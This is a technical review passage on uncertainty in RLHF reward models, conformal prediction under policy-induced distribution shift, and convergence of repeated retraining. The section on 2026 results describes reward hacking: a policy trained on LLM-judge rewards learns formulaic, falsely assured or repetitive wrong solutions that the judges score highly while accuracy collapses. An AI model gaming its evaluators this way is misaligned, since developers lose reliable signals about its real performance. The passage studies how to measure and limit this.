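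A developer who can do only one training run would welcome this, but it is doubtful that the uncertainty estimate is responsible. All 160 GPT-2 policies were trained on the mean of the same ten heads, so the reward model's errors were identical in every run, and the differences between the policies must come from randomness in PPO. In the published algorithm, the ordinary policies have a KL coefficient of 1 and the weighted ones a coefficient of σ², which averaged more than 4 on benchmark responses. A stronger KL penalty could by itself make the runs more alike. Training a third group with a constant coefficient of the same average size would show whether it did.

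In the other six combinations, a language model such as Gemini or DeepSeek-V3 gave an interval for how people might rate a text's aesthetic value. The training reward was drawn at random from this interval, and the "true" reward was its midpoint. The errors therefore averaged zero and had exactly the variance that the method used. This shows that the weighting can handle random noise of known size, but the setup excluded errors that a policy could systematically exploit.

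### Two results from 2026

Math problems allow a stricter check, because a program can compare each answer with the correct one while the policy trains on a model's judgment. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, January 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems this way. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability it gave to "Yes". At first the policy served as its own evaluator. Accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, almost exactly as it did when the reward came from the answer key.

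Rentschler and Roberts kept training far beyond this point. The reward continued to rise, but accuracy collapsed. The solutions had become formulaic, with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical conclusion, or the final answer repeated over and over.

To prevent this, they averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators, which were the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed while the reward rose. The policy had found wrong solutions to which most of the evaluators gave high probability.

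The ensemble had no explicit penalty for disagreement, but averaging log-probabilities has a similar effect. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the average log-probability is the same as if all four had given 31%. The ordinary average of the probabilities would be about 75%. The evaluators also came from four separately developed model families, so they were presumably more diverse than T5 models that differ only in a random seed. A stronger disagreement penalty might have delayed the collapse, but it could not have penalized solutions that all four accepted.

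Outside information did help. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

In November 2026, Agnihotri and Kapoor reported a more encouraging result in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on harder mathematics problems. The judge was a 26-billion-parameter model with an extra output layer trained to choose among stated options. It gave a probability that the final answer was correct, averaged over both orders of the options. They then calibrated this probability with a two-parameter formula, which they had fitted to 1,024 labeled responses from other models and kept fixed during training. The calibrated probability was the reward, with no separate deduction for uncertainty.

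Training lasted 100 steps, with 32 problems per step and 8 responses to each, for a total of 25,600 responses from the changing policy. A program checked every answer, but training did not use the results. The judge's expected calibration error on these responses was 0.074. The same underlying model, calibrated the same way, had an error of 0.141 when the probability came from its ordinary next-word prediction. The difference between average reward and accuracy stayed stable throughout. Accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key. Training on random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points, so the improvement came from the judge.

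This measurement compares stated confidence with the truth on the policy's own outputs, which the earlier penalty experiments did not do. The result conflicts less with the January result than it seems to, because Rentschler and Roberts also matched the answer key at first and saw the collapse only after accuracy had leveled off. Agnihotri and Kapoor trained for 100 steps on 3,200 prompts, less than one pass through their 5,584 problems, and accuracy rose by under 5 points. Their run may have ended before the policy had changed enough to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Continuing it for another thousand steps would help test this and take fairly little compute, as each run needed only two GPUs.

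The judges also differed. The one in the November experiment was about 15 times as large as the policy. In January, the policy was one of its own judges, and the largest of the others was only about three times its size. The form of the reward may matter too. With a logarithmic reward, raising a judge's probability of "Yes" from 0.1% to 10% adds 4.6 points, while raising it from 10% to 100% adds only 2.3. The policy can therefore gain a lot by making an obviously wrong answer look slightly less wrong. When the reward is the probability itself, the same two changes add 0.1 and 0.9.

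Calibration did not hold everywhere in the November experiment. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained on only the 1,758 problems that the original policy mostly failed. On these problems the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, so the expected calibration error must have been at least 0.11. The policy still improved by 1.9 points on the separate test, but did slightly worse than one trained on the answer key. The calibration labels came from before training and from other models. Methods that reweight GRPO with conformal intervals also rely on earlier data.

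A large judge can often solve a mathematics problem itself, and its confidence may be reliable mainly when it can. Helpfulness and tone have no such answer to work out, and neither the January collapse nor the November calibration test involved them.

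## Can a coverage guarantee survive a shift that the policy causes?

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build intervals that contain the true value with a chosen frequency, even if the model is poor. This guarantee holds when the past errors and the new cases come from the same distribution. Policy training breaks this condition, so researchers have tried to adjust the intervals and, more recently, to limit how much the policy changes.

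### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a reward model predicts ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, and the developer held nine rated responses out of training. On these nine, its predictions are off by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.6 points. To get 80% coverage, the developer takes the eighth smallest error, 1.3, as the half-width of every new interval. A response with a predicted rating of 6 gets the interval from 4.7 to 7.3.

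If we sort the nine old errors and the new response's error from smallest to largest, the new one is equally likely to land in any of the ten places. It has an 80% chance of landing in the first eight, and if it does, the interval contains the true rating. In general, with n held-out errors and a coverage target of 1 − α, the interval's half-width is the error at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With nine errors, a 95% target would require the tenth smallest, which doesn't exist, so the interval would have to be infinite.

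The ten places are equally likely only if the ten cases are exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. When it is met, the guarantee holds even if the reward model is badly misspecified. In the earlier example about response length, a few hundred rated responses of 300 and 400 words would make the intervals wide enough. Ratings of 100-word and 200-word responses would not, because the straight line fits those well.

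The guarantee is also an average over responses. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the reward model is wrong only on the rare response C, where it is off by 6 points. A held-out set from the reference policy almost always gives a 90% interval of zero width. The interval's coverage is 99.9% for that policy, but it falls to 35% after training without an uncertainty penalty raises C's share to 65%.

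### Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* introduces UARM, which trains on datasets with ratings because a comparison gives no numerical reward for an interval to contain. Its reward model predicts K + 1 quantiles of the rating, which divide the scale into K steps that should each contain an equal share of the ratings. For each held-out response, UARM finds the smallest m for which the narrowest run of m neighboring steps contains the actual rating. The conformal procedure uses m in place of the error and selects one value of m for all new responses. The intervals still differ in width because the steps are wider where the model predicts more variation in ratings.

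The proof of average coverage requires each longer run of steps to contain the shorter ones, although the paper assumes this only for a second theorem, about coverage for individual responses. The condition can fail when raters split into two camps, because the shortest run may move from one camp to the other as m grows.

UARM then uses the widths to change the advantage that GRPO gives each response in the group sampled for a prompt. The advantage sets how strongly training pushes the policy toward or away from that response:

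advantage = (reward − group mean)/(group standard deviation)

In the paper's example, the prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A wordy response full of buzzwords gets a reward of 20, a helpful one gets 8, and the mean reward for the group of four responses is 9. The advantages are 1.66 for the wordy response and −0.15 for the helpful one, so training discourages the better answer.

To correct this, UARM converts each interval's width into a noise variance. It subtracts the average noise variance from the variance of the group's rewards to get a signal variance S, and computes

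advantage = S/(S + the response's noise variance) · (reward − group mean)/√S

Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the wordy response and 1 for each of the others. The wordy response's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.40, but the helpful response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.22, because the outlier still raises the group mean. If the wordy response had a noise variance of 200, the average noise variance would exceed the variance of the rewards. S would then shrink to a tiny constant, and the group would have almost no effect on training.

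UARM's conversion from interval width to variance makes this more likely. It divides the full width of the interval by the normal quantile z, which is about 1.64 for 90% coverage. For normally distributed noise, the full width is 2z standard deviations, so the formula gives four times the correct variance.

The experiments tested how well the intervals identify accurate predictions. On each of three datasets, they measured how much of the variation in ratings the predictions explained for the half of the responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty.

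| Dataset | Random half | Best other method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 36% | 53% | 54% |
| UltraFeedback | 56% | 77% | 79% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 96% | 99% |

UARM does slightly better on this measure, but the measure also improves when the predictions themselves are better. The paper reports no coverage figures. Its abstract says that UARM reduces reward hacking, but the experiments include no policy training, which the paper leaves to future work.

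The coverage theorem assumes that the responses sampled during policy training are exchangeable with the calibration data, which are 20% of each dataset's training split. This assumption fails from the start because the responses in these datasets don't come from the reference policy. Even if they did, and the prompts were of the same kind, the assumption would hold only until the first policy update. The reweighting could still help without the guarantee if the intervals are wider for responses that the reward model overrates. Testing this would require ratings of responses from a policy trained with UARM.

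### How much coverage a shift can cost

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction to decide how many responses GRPO should sample for each problem. On mathematics, the policy samples 2 answers, then increases the total to 4, 8, 16 and at most 32, stopping once a conformal set of plausible answers contains only one. Across six benchmarks in mathematics, science and code, the method used 49 to 70% fewer samples than a fixed group of 32, with about the same accuracy.

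They also prove a bound for the case in which the new cases come from a different distribution. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With n calibration cases,

coverage after the shift ≥ 1 − α − (total variation distance) − 1/(n + 1)

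For intervals with 90% coverage, this bound guarantees no coverage once the distance reaches 0.9. By Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most √(KL/2). If we ignore the small last term, the bound therefore guarantees 80% coverage at a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, 40% at 0.5 nats, and none beyond 1.6 nats. The true distance can be smaller than Pinsker's limit. For best-of-n sampling, one can calculate the distance exactly, and it reaches 0.9 at n = 47, or about 2.9 nats. For other policies, a developer can estimate it by averaging max(0, 1 − π₀/π) over responses from the trained policy.

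The bound describes the worst case, in which all the shifted probability goes to responses outside their intervals. Optimization against a reward model can come close to this case. In the three-response example, the distance is 0.70 and coverage falls by 0.65.

Fayyazi and colleagues tested the bound by changing the problems while keeping the policy fixed. They calibrated on grade-school mathematics with a coverage target of 88%. Coverage was 77% on the harder problems of MATH-500 and 70% on graduate-level science questions. Both figures are above the bounds they calculated from estimated distances of 0.15 and 0.29. But they estimated these distances from a few features, such as solve rate and vocabulary overlap, and the distance between full distributions is at least as large as the distance between summaries of them. Grade-school problems are easy to tell from graduate science questions,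 so the true distance between them must be close to 1, and at that distance the bound guarantees nothing.

C-GRPO recalibrates every 50 training steps to account for the changing policy. The current policy generates new answers to 200 held-out problems, and a program checks them. This restores exchangeability for the policy at that moment, but the drift starts again with the next step. Coverage on held-out problems never fell more than 0.2 percentage points below the target, though the target was adjusted to what the policy could solve.

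In RLHF, people would have to rate the new responses. Collecting 200 ratings per checkpoint is feasible, and a 90% interval calibrated on them would typically miss its target coverage by about 2 percentage points. But correct coverage alone does not improve the policy. If every response gets the same half-width, subtracting it lowers all rewards equally and leaves the best policy unchanged. Average coverage doesn't ensure that overrated responses get wider intervals.

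### Reweighting the calibration data

Tibshirani and colleagues' 2019 method for covariate shift keeps the old calibration responses but counts them unequally. Each gets an importance weight,

w = π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)

The new response also gets a weight, and the method treats its unknown error as infinite. The half-width is the smallest number such that errors no larger than it carry at least 1 − α of the total weight. In many applications one has to estimate w, but here one can compute it exactly because a language model gives the exact probability of any response.

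In the three-response example, the weights are about 0.2 for A, 1.6 for B and 646 for C. Suppose a calibration set of 1,000 responses contains C once. That response has about 65% of the weight, so the 90% half-width for a new A or B is 6 points, even though the reward model scores both correctly. For a new C, its own weight is about 39% of the total, so the interval is infinite. These intervals have valid coverage, but they do not help a developer rank the responses.

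This method assumes that the new distribution does not depend on the calibration data. Fannjiang and colleagues removed this assumption in their work on protein design. They drew new proteins with probability proportional to exp(λ · predicted fitness), which has the same form as the optimal RLHF policy with λ = 1/β and a uniform reference policy. Their weight for a data point depends on how likely the design procedure would be to propose that protein if the new protein had replaced it in the training data. Because the new protein's label is unknown, one has to repeat the calculation for every candidate label.

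A naive implementation of this method needs n + 1 model fits for each candidate label. Fannjiang and colleagues reduce this to n + 1 fits in total for ridge regression and Gaussian processes, and their training sets had between 96 and 384 proteins. UltraFeedback has 62,000 comparisons, so the method would need 62,001 fits, and each would require training a new reward model and a new policy.

The developer can avoid these fits by splitting the data, training the reward model and the policy on one part and keeping the other for calibration. Given the first part, the policy is fixed, so the calibration responses are independent of the new ones and the ordinary weights are valid. This works only if the developer doesn't use the calibration labels in any decision about the policy, including the choice of β and checkpoint. If the developer adds those labels to the training data for the next reward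 model, the next policy will depend on them.

Repeated loops have a further complication, because each round's data depend on all earlier rounds. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, give a formula for this case. Write f for the joint density of the n + 1 data points in a given order. The weight of point i is

(sum of f over all orders in which i comes last)/(sum of f over all orders)

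If the points are exchangeable, f is the same for every order and each weight is 1/(n + 1). The coverage proof works for any f, so exchangeability only makes the weights easy to calculate. Without it, f must be evaluated for every order of the data, and 20 data points have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. In RLHF, evaluating f for even one order would require knowing which reward models and policies would have resulted if the data had arrived in that order. Prinster and colleagues call the general form impractical and derive versions that need less computation for loops in which a model chooses its next data point.

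### The cost in labels

Even with exact weights, a fixed set of old labels gives finite intervals only when the shift is small enough. Under π₀, the average weight is exactly 1, so n calibration responses have an expected total weight of n. A new response gets a finite 90% interval only if its weight is at most a tenth of the total including itself, which means a weight of at most about n/9. For responses from the trained policy, the average of log w is the KL divergence from π₀, by definition. A typical response therefore has a weight of roughly exp(KL), and a finite interval for it requires about 9 · exp(KL) labeled responses.

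The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision as the n weighted ones. It is roughly n divided by the average of w² under π₀. This average equals the average of w under π, which is at least exp(KL), so n old labels give about the precision of at most n · exp(−KL) new ones.

| KL divergence | exp(KL) | Labels for a finite 90% interval | Effective size of 62,000 labels, at most |
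|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 7.4 | 67 | 8,400 |
| 10 nats | 22,000 | 200,000 | 3 |
| 100 nats | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 2.4 × 10⁴⁴ | less than 1 |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, and the exact number of labels needed depends on how the weights are distributed. Best-of-n sampling is a favorable case because it makes no response more than n times as likely. For the best of 1,000, at 5.9 nats, about 9,000 labels would give every response a finite interval.

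Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further from the reference policy, up to the roughly 100 nats that Bai and colleagues reported. That averages only half a nat per token in a 200-token response, but the differences add up. At this distance, a calibration set from the reference policy will almost certainly contain no responses similar enough to the trained policy's output to receive significant weight. Ackermann and colleagues propose using the same kind of ratio to reweight old comparisons when refitting the reward model. A developer who wants valid and finite intervals has to keep the policy close to the old data or collect labels on newer responses.

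### Limiting the policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start from the amount of risk that a user accepts and look for the most strongly optimized policy that the existing data can support. Risk means the average of a loss, such as 1 for a response with a false claim and 0 for any other. The method needs a safe policy π₀ whose risk is already below the accepted level α. It combines this with the optimized policy π by capping how much more likely any response may become:

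π_c(y | x) is proportional to min(π(y | x), c · π₀(y | x))

A small cap c gives the safe policy, and a large one gives the optimized policy. In the three-response example, c = 10 lowers C's share from 65% to 2.7% and gives an average true reward of 0.38, compared with −1.13 for the optimized policy and 0.10 for the reference. With c = 100, C's share is 22% and the average is −0.09.

To choose c, the method estimates each capped policy's risk from the observed losses, using importance weights and assuming the worst possible loss for the next response. It starts at the smallest cap and stops before the first one whose estimated risk exceeds α. This order avoids picking the best-looking policy from all the estimates, which would favor policies whose risk was underestimated by chance.

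For losses between 0 and 1, the guarantee is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, 1 − α) · s

Here s is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one swaps one data point for another. With α = 0.1 and s = 0.05, the limit is 14.5%. The theorem also assumes bounded losses, a stable distribution of prompts and exact weights over all orders of the data. It does not strictly cover the implementation, which approximates these weights by treating earlier policies as one mixture and estimates the largest possible weight from samples.

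This approach is attractive for RLHF because the calibration uses observed losses and never the reward model's scores, so an error shared by every reward model in an ensemble would not affect the guarantee. But people would have to judge the losses, and the number of labels needed limits how far the policy can move. Because the method assumes the worst loss for the next response, accepting a weight of W at α = 0.1 takes at least about 9W labels, even if every calibration response had zero loss. With 62,000 labels from π₀, W can be at most about 6,900, which keeps the KL divergence below 8.8 nats. Labels from later capped policies can extend this range in stages.

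Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on choosing training data for regression models and on designing sequences that imitate biological molecules. For the sequences, they trained a 14-million-parameter language model with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and used a program to check the constraints. Without control, more than 80% of the model's sequences soon violated them. Policy control kept the violation rate close to the chosen limit, and some loose limits, above 60%, also gave slightly better sequences because the model wasted fewer attempts. They also filtered false claims from medical answers, but that experiment adjusted a threshold on fixed answers and did not change a policy.

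A limit on expected loss still allows a single run to deploy a high-risk policy. If a procedure deploys a policy with no risk in 80% of runs and one with 50% risk in the rest, its expected risk is 10%. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims for a stricter guarantee, that the deployed policy's risk exceeds α with probability at most δ.

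Their method compares a finite set of candidate policies, such as the same model at different temperatures. It estimates each candidate's risk and adds a safety margin, chosen so that with probability 1 − δ no candidate's risk is underestimated by more than the margin. It computes the margin by randomly simulating the estimation errors, and it approximates the weights over all orders with a fast matrix algorithm. It then deploys a candidate whose estimate plus margin is below α. If no candidate qualifies, it deploys a known safe policy.

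The guarantee becomes exact only as the number of rounds goes to infinity. It also requires a fixed positive lower limit on the probability of every action, which is reasonable when a policy chooses among a few options. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens, so the lower limit could be at most 10⁻⁹⁴⁰, and convergence could be far too slow to be useful in practice.

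Guo and colleagues tested the method with feedback on breast cancer diagnosis and stock selection, where it kept the risk below the limit in the required share of runs. On SafetyBench, a set of safety questions for language models, the policy could reduce its errors by refusing to answer. That test used a sequence of models fixed in advance, none of which learned from the data collected during the test.

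## When does repeated retraining converge in theory?

Intervals calibrated on the current policy's responses become unreliable again once the developer refits the reward model and trains the next policy against it. This cycle ends only if refitting eventually returns the same reward model, because the distribution of responses then stops changing. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) studies prediction intervals for loops that have converged. Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition that guarantees convergence, and their theory covers any model whose use changes its own data.

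### Stable and optimal models

Let ℓ(z; φ) be the loss of a model with parameters φ on a data point z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(φ) = E[ℓ(z; φ)], with z drawn from D(φ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. Finding one is hard because changing φ changes both the predictions and the data. Retraining avoids this difficulty by treating the latest data as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues call it repeated risk minimization. Each round replaces φ with

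G(φ) = the φ′ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; φ′)], with z drawn from D(φ)

A performatively stable model satisfies G(φ) = φ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2025) point out in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* that a developer can test for stability by refitting on current data and checking whether the loss improves. The same data can't establish optimality, because they don't show how well another model would do on the data its own use would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing people hear challenges their beliefs.

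Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each coin has a mark X, either +1 or −1, and lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εφX. The model predicts 1/2 + φX, and the loss is the squared error. μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect on the outcome. The stable model has φ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has φ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the results for coins marked +1 are:

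| Model | φ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance once in use | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Only the stable model is calibrated. The optimal model overstates the chance of heads. Doing so makes heads more likely and the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the loss by more than the miscalibration raises it. A developer who wants reliable probabilities would prefer the stable model here, despite its higher loss.

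### The convergence theorem

The theorem has three conditions:

- The distribution map has sensitivity ε. If φ changes by one unit, the distribution D(φ) moves by at most ε. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the smallest average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The loss is L-smooth. Moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient of the loss with respect to φ by at most L. Perdomo and colleagues also assume the same limit for changes in φ, but the argument below doesn't need it.
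- The loss is γ-strongly convex. For every data point, it curves upward by at least γ in every direction of φ.

Under these conditions, any two starting models φ and φ′ satisfy

‖G(φ) − G(φ′)‖ ≤ (εL/γ) · ‖φ − φ′‖

If ε is below γ/L, each refit multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εL/γ. There is then exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable model about a thousandfold. With a factor of 0.99, the same reduction can take almost 700 rounds.

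The proof compares slopes at a single point. Let v = G(φ′) − G(φ), and consider the average gradient of the loss at G(φ′). On data from D(φ), the minimum lies at G(φ), a distance ‖v‖ away, so strong convexity makes the gradient's inner product with v at least γ‖v‖². On data from D(φ′), the minimum is at G(φ′) itself, so the gradient there is zero (or, at the edge of the allowed range, has an inner product with v of at most zero). The two gradients differ only because the data differ. Smoothness and sensitivity limit this difference to εL‖φ − φ′‖. Therefore

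γ‖v‖² ≤ εL · ‖φ − φ′‖ · ‖v‖

and dividing by γ‖v‖ gives the result. More curvature means that a given change in the data moves the minimum less.

### When the condition fails

Suppose every data point equals 1 + εφ and the loss is (z − φ)². Then L and γ are both 2, so the condition is simply ε < 1. The best fit to the data is their mean, so each refit sets φ to 1 + εφ. Starting from zero, retraining gives:

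| Refits | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 3.64 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 4 | 5.37 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 10 | 25.96 |

With ε = 0.5, φ converges to 2. With ε = 1, no stable model exists. With ε = 1.2, a stable model exists at φ = −5, but retraining moves away from it unless φ starts exactly there. Perdomo and colleagues use this example to show that the limit on ε cannot be raised in general.

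The other conditions matter too. Suppose the loss is zφ, which has no curvature in φ, with φ between −1 and 1 and data at z = εφ. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 forever from any start except zero, however small ε is. A sudden change in the data can also rule out a stable model. Suppose the outcome is 1 if φ is at most 1/2 and 0 if φ is higher, and the loss is again the squared error. Retraining then moves every model up to 1/2 to 1 and every model above 1/2 to 0, so no model is stable.

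The condition covers the worst case, so a loop that violates it may still converge. Perdomo and colleagues simulated credit scoring on real financial records, with applicants who changed their features to get better scores. When they replaced each full refit with one gradient step, the loop converged for the smaller values of ε, although every value they tested was too large for convergence to be guaranteed with that method.

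In practice, each round of retraining also uses only a finite sample from D(φ). Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to within a distance r of the stable model if ε is below γ/(2L), but the required sample per round grows roughly as (1/(εr))ᵐ, where m is the dimension of the data. With 512 features and εr = 0.1, each round needs about 10⁵¹² data points, so the guarantee is useless at that dimension.

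Above the threshold, a stable model can be hard to find by any method, not just simple retraining. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard when εL/γ is slightly above 1. This makes the problem as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which they consider an efficient algorithm unlikely. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data depend on φ through a linear function plus a constant. It applies to problems with many parameters, since the stable model in the scalar example is easy to calculate.

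A developer can lower εL/γ by adding a regularization term, which increases γ. But Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the meaningful stable models. In the scalar example with ε = 1.2, adding 0.5φ² to the loss changes each refit to (1 + 1.2φ)/1.5, and retraining converges to about 3.33. The data this model produces have a mean of 5, so its prediction is a third too low, whereas the original stable model at −5 matches the mean of its data exactly.

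### How far a stable model can be from the best one

If the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most K when a data point moves by one unit, Perdomo and colleagues prove that

‖optimal φ − stable φ‖ ≤ 2Kε/γ

In the coin example, with φ between 0 and 1, K and γ are both 2, so the bound is 0.4. The actual distance is only 0.083.

A short distance between parameters doesn't guarantee that the stable model is good. Suppose φ lies between −1 and 1, the data are at z = 0.8φ, and the loss is φ²/2 − φz. All the conditions of the convergence theorem hold, with L = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8. Each refit multiplies φ by 0.8, so retraining converges to zero. But zero is the worst model in the range, because the performative risk, −0.3φ², is highest there.

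Adding z²/2 to the loss turns it into (φ − z)²/2. This term doesn't contain φ, so each refit produces the same model as before. But the performative risk becomes 0.02φ², which is lowest at zero, so the same sequence of models now converges to the best one. We therefore can't tell from the refits alone which of these cases applies.

### When the model is a policy

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to policies whose deployment may change both the rewards and the transition probabilities (the chances of moving from one state to another). A policy is performatively stable if it earns the highest reward in the environment that its own deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more after the environment changed in response to that other policy.

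One of their examples has a single state and two actions, A and B. If the policy chooses A with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − εθ for A and 1/2 + εθ for B. With ε = 0.2, the average reward is

1/2 + 0.2 · θ(1 − 2θ)

B gives a higher reward whenever θ is above zero, so the only stable policy always chooses B and gets a reward of 0.5. The optimal policy chooses A a quarter of the time and gets 0.525, because choosing A occasionally increases the reward from B.

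To make retraining converge, Mandal and colleagues subtract a quadratic penalty with weight λ from the objective. In this example the penalty is (λ/2) · (θ² + (1 − θ)²), which favors an even mix of actions. Each round then sets θ to 1/2 − 0.2θ/λ, or to zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.1 and a start at θ = 0.5, θ alternates between 0 and 0.5 forever. With λ = 0.4 and the same start, θ moves to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.3125 and converges to 1/3, where the policy earns an average reward of about 0.522. This is more than the stable policy earns without a penalty. A very large λ, however, would push θ toward 1/2 and the average reward back toward 0.5.

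For problems with S states, the penalty applies to the expected number of visits to each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted by a factor η per step. If a change of one unit in these visits changes the rewards by at most ε_r and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p, retraining converges when

λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S · ε_p)/(1 − η)⁴

This guarantee is very conservative. It requires λ above 4.8 in the two-action example, where any λ above 0.2 is enough. With 25 states, a discount factor of 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and fixed transitions, it requires λ above 300,000. If there are four actions and no reward exceeds 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, while the penalty is at least 150,000. The policy would then spread its visits as evenly as possible, and the rewards would have almost no effect on it.

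Mandal and colleagues also ran simulations on a grid, where one agent retrained its policy and others could override its moves. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge when the other agents reacted too abruptly to small changes in the policy. When they reacted more smoothly, retraining converged only if λ was large enough, and it converged faster with larger values.

They also prove that, with a suitable λ, the reward lost relative to the optimal policy shrinks to zero as the environment becomes less sensitive. When the learner sees only samples, they add a coverage condition, which requires that the best policy for the new environment visit each state-action pair at most B times as often as the deployed policy does. This bounds the same kind of ratio as the importance weights in conformal prediction, which can become very large after policy training.

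Later papers relax other parts of the setup. The original convergence time depends on the number of states, which makes it impractical for large problems. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, Mandal and Radanović (2024) prove convergence for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) allows the environment to depend on its own previous state and on the current policy, and its convergence result requires a similar amount of regularization.

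Retraining can also converge without improving the policy. In a simulation with five states and four actions, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) started retraining from a policy that chose every action equally often. That policy was already stable, so retraining did not change it, while a method designed to find the performative optimum reached a better policy.

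The KL penalty in RLHF also limits how much the policy changes when the reward changes. Whether the penalty is strong enough for repeated retraining to converge depends on how the refitted reward model responds to the policy. Mandal and colleagues say that their results extend to other strongly convex penalties.

### Stability of a mixture

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, drop all conditions on the distribution map by accepting a weaker kind of stability. In each round t, an algorithm chooses a model φₜ, deploys it, and receives a data point zₜ from D(φₜ). Its regret after T rounds is the total loss of the chosen models minus that of the best single model in hindsight, on the same data. A no-regret algorithm keeps its average regret per round below a bound that goes to zero as T grows, whatever the data.

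Their theorem concerns a mixture that picks one of φ₁, …, φ_T at random each time it makes a prediction. In expectation over the data,

(average loss of the mixture) ≤ (lowest average loss of any single model on the mixture's data) + regret/T

The mixture weights the distributions D(φ₁), …, D(φ_T) equally. The algorithm chooses φₜ before it sees zₜ, so the observed difference in loss between φₜ and any fixed alternative is an unbiased estimate of the expected difference under D(φₜ). In the proof, the estimation errors average to zero, leaving only the regret. Besides low regret, the theorem requires a bounded loss and a deterministic algorithm.

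This guarantee doesn't mean that the models converge or that any of them is stable. In the earlier example, where the outcome is 1 for models up to 1/2 and 0 above, retraining on only the latest data makes the model alternate between 0 and 1. Refitting on all past data instead gives 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, approaching 1/2. None of these models is stable, since 1/2 always produces an outcome of 1 and the slightly higher models always produce 0. But 1/2 is the best single prediction for the pooled data, which contain equal numbers of both outcomes.

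Refitting on all past data is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex and the size of its gradient is at most M. After T rounds, the average regret is at most M²(log T + 1)/(2γT), where γ is the strong convexity constant. Gradient descent is also no-regret, even if the loss is convex but not strongly convex. A related theorem allows the data in each round to depend on every model deployed so far, as they do when each policy continues from the previous one. The guarantee then applies to the sequence of models on the data they produced.

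A stable mixture can still be bad. Farina and Perdomo mention cases where stable solutions maximize the performative risk, and the scalar example with ε = 1.2 becomes one if φ is restricted to values between 0 and 10. Retraining on the latest data reaches φ = 10 after seven refits and stays there, because the data are then at 13 and 10 is the closest allowed value. Refitting on all past data takes about 160 rounds to reach 10. The squared error at this stable model is 9, the highest in the range, compared with 1 at φ = 0.

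Deployments can also be expensive. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo give an algorithm for convex losses that finds a stable mixture of models in roughly d · log(1/accuracy) deployments, where d is the number of parameters. For 512 parameters and an accuracy of 0.001, this is about 3,500 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. They also prove that no method can do much better at high accuracy on the worst distribution maps. If εL/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of these models gives a single stable model, even at exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can fail.

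### A stable signal under strong feedback

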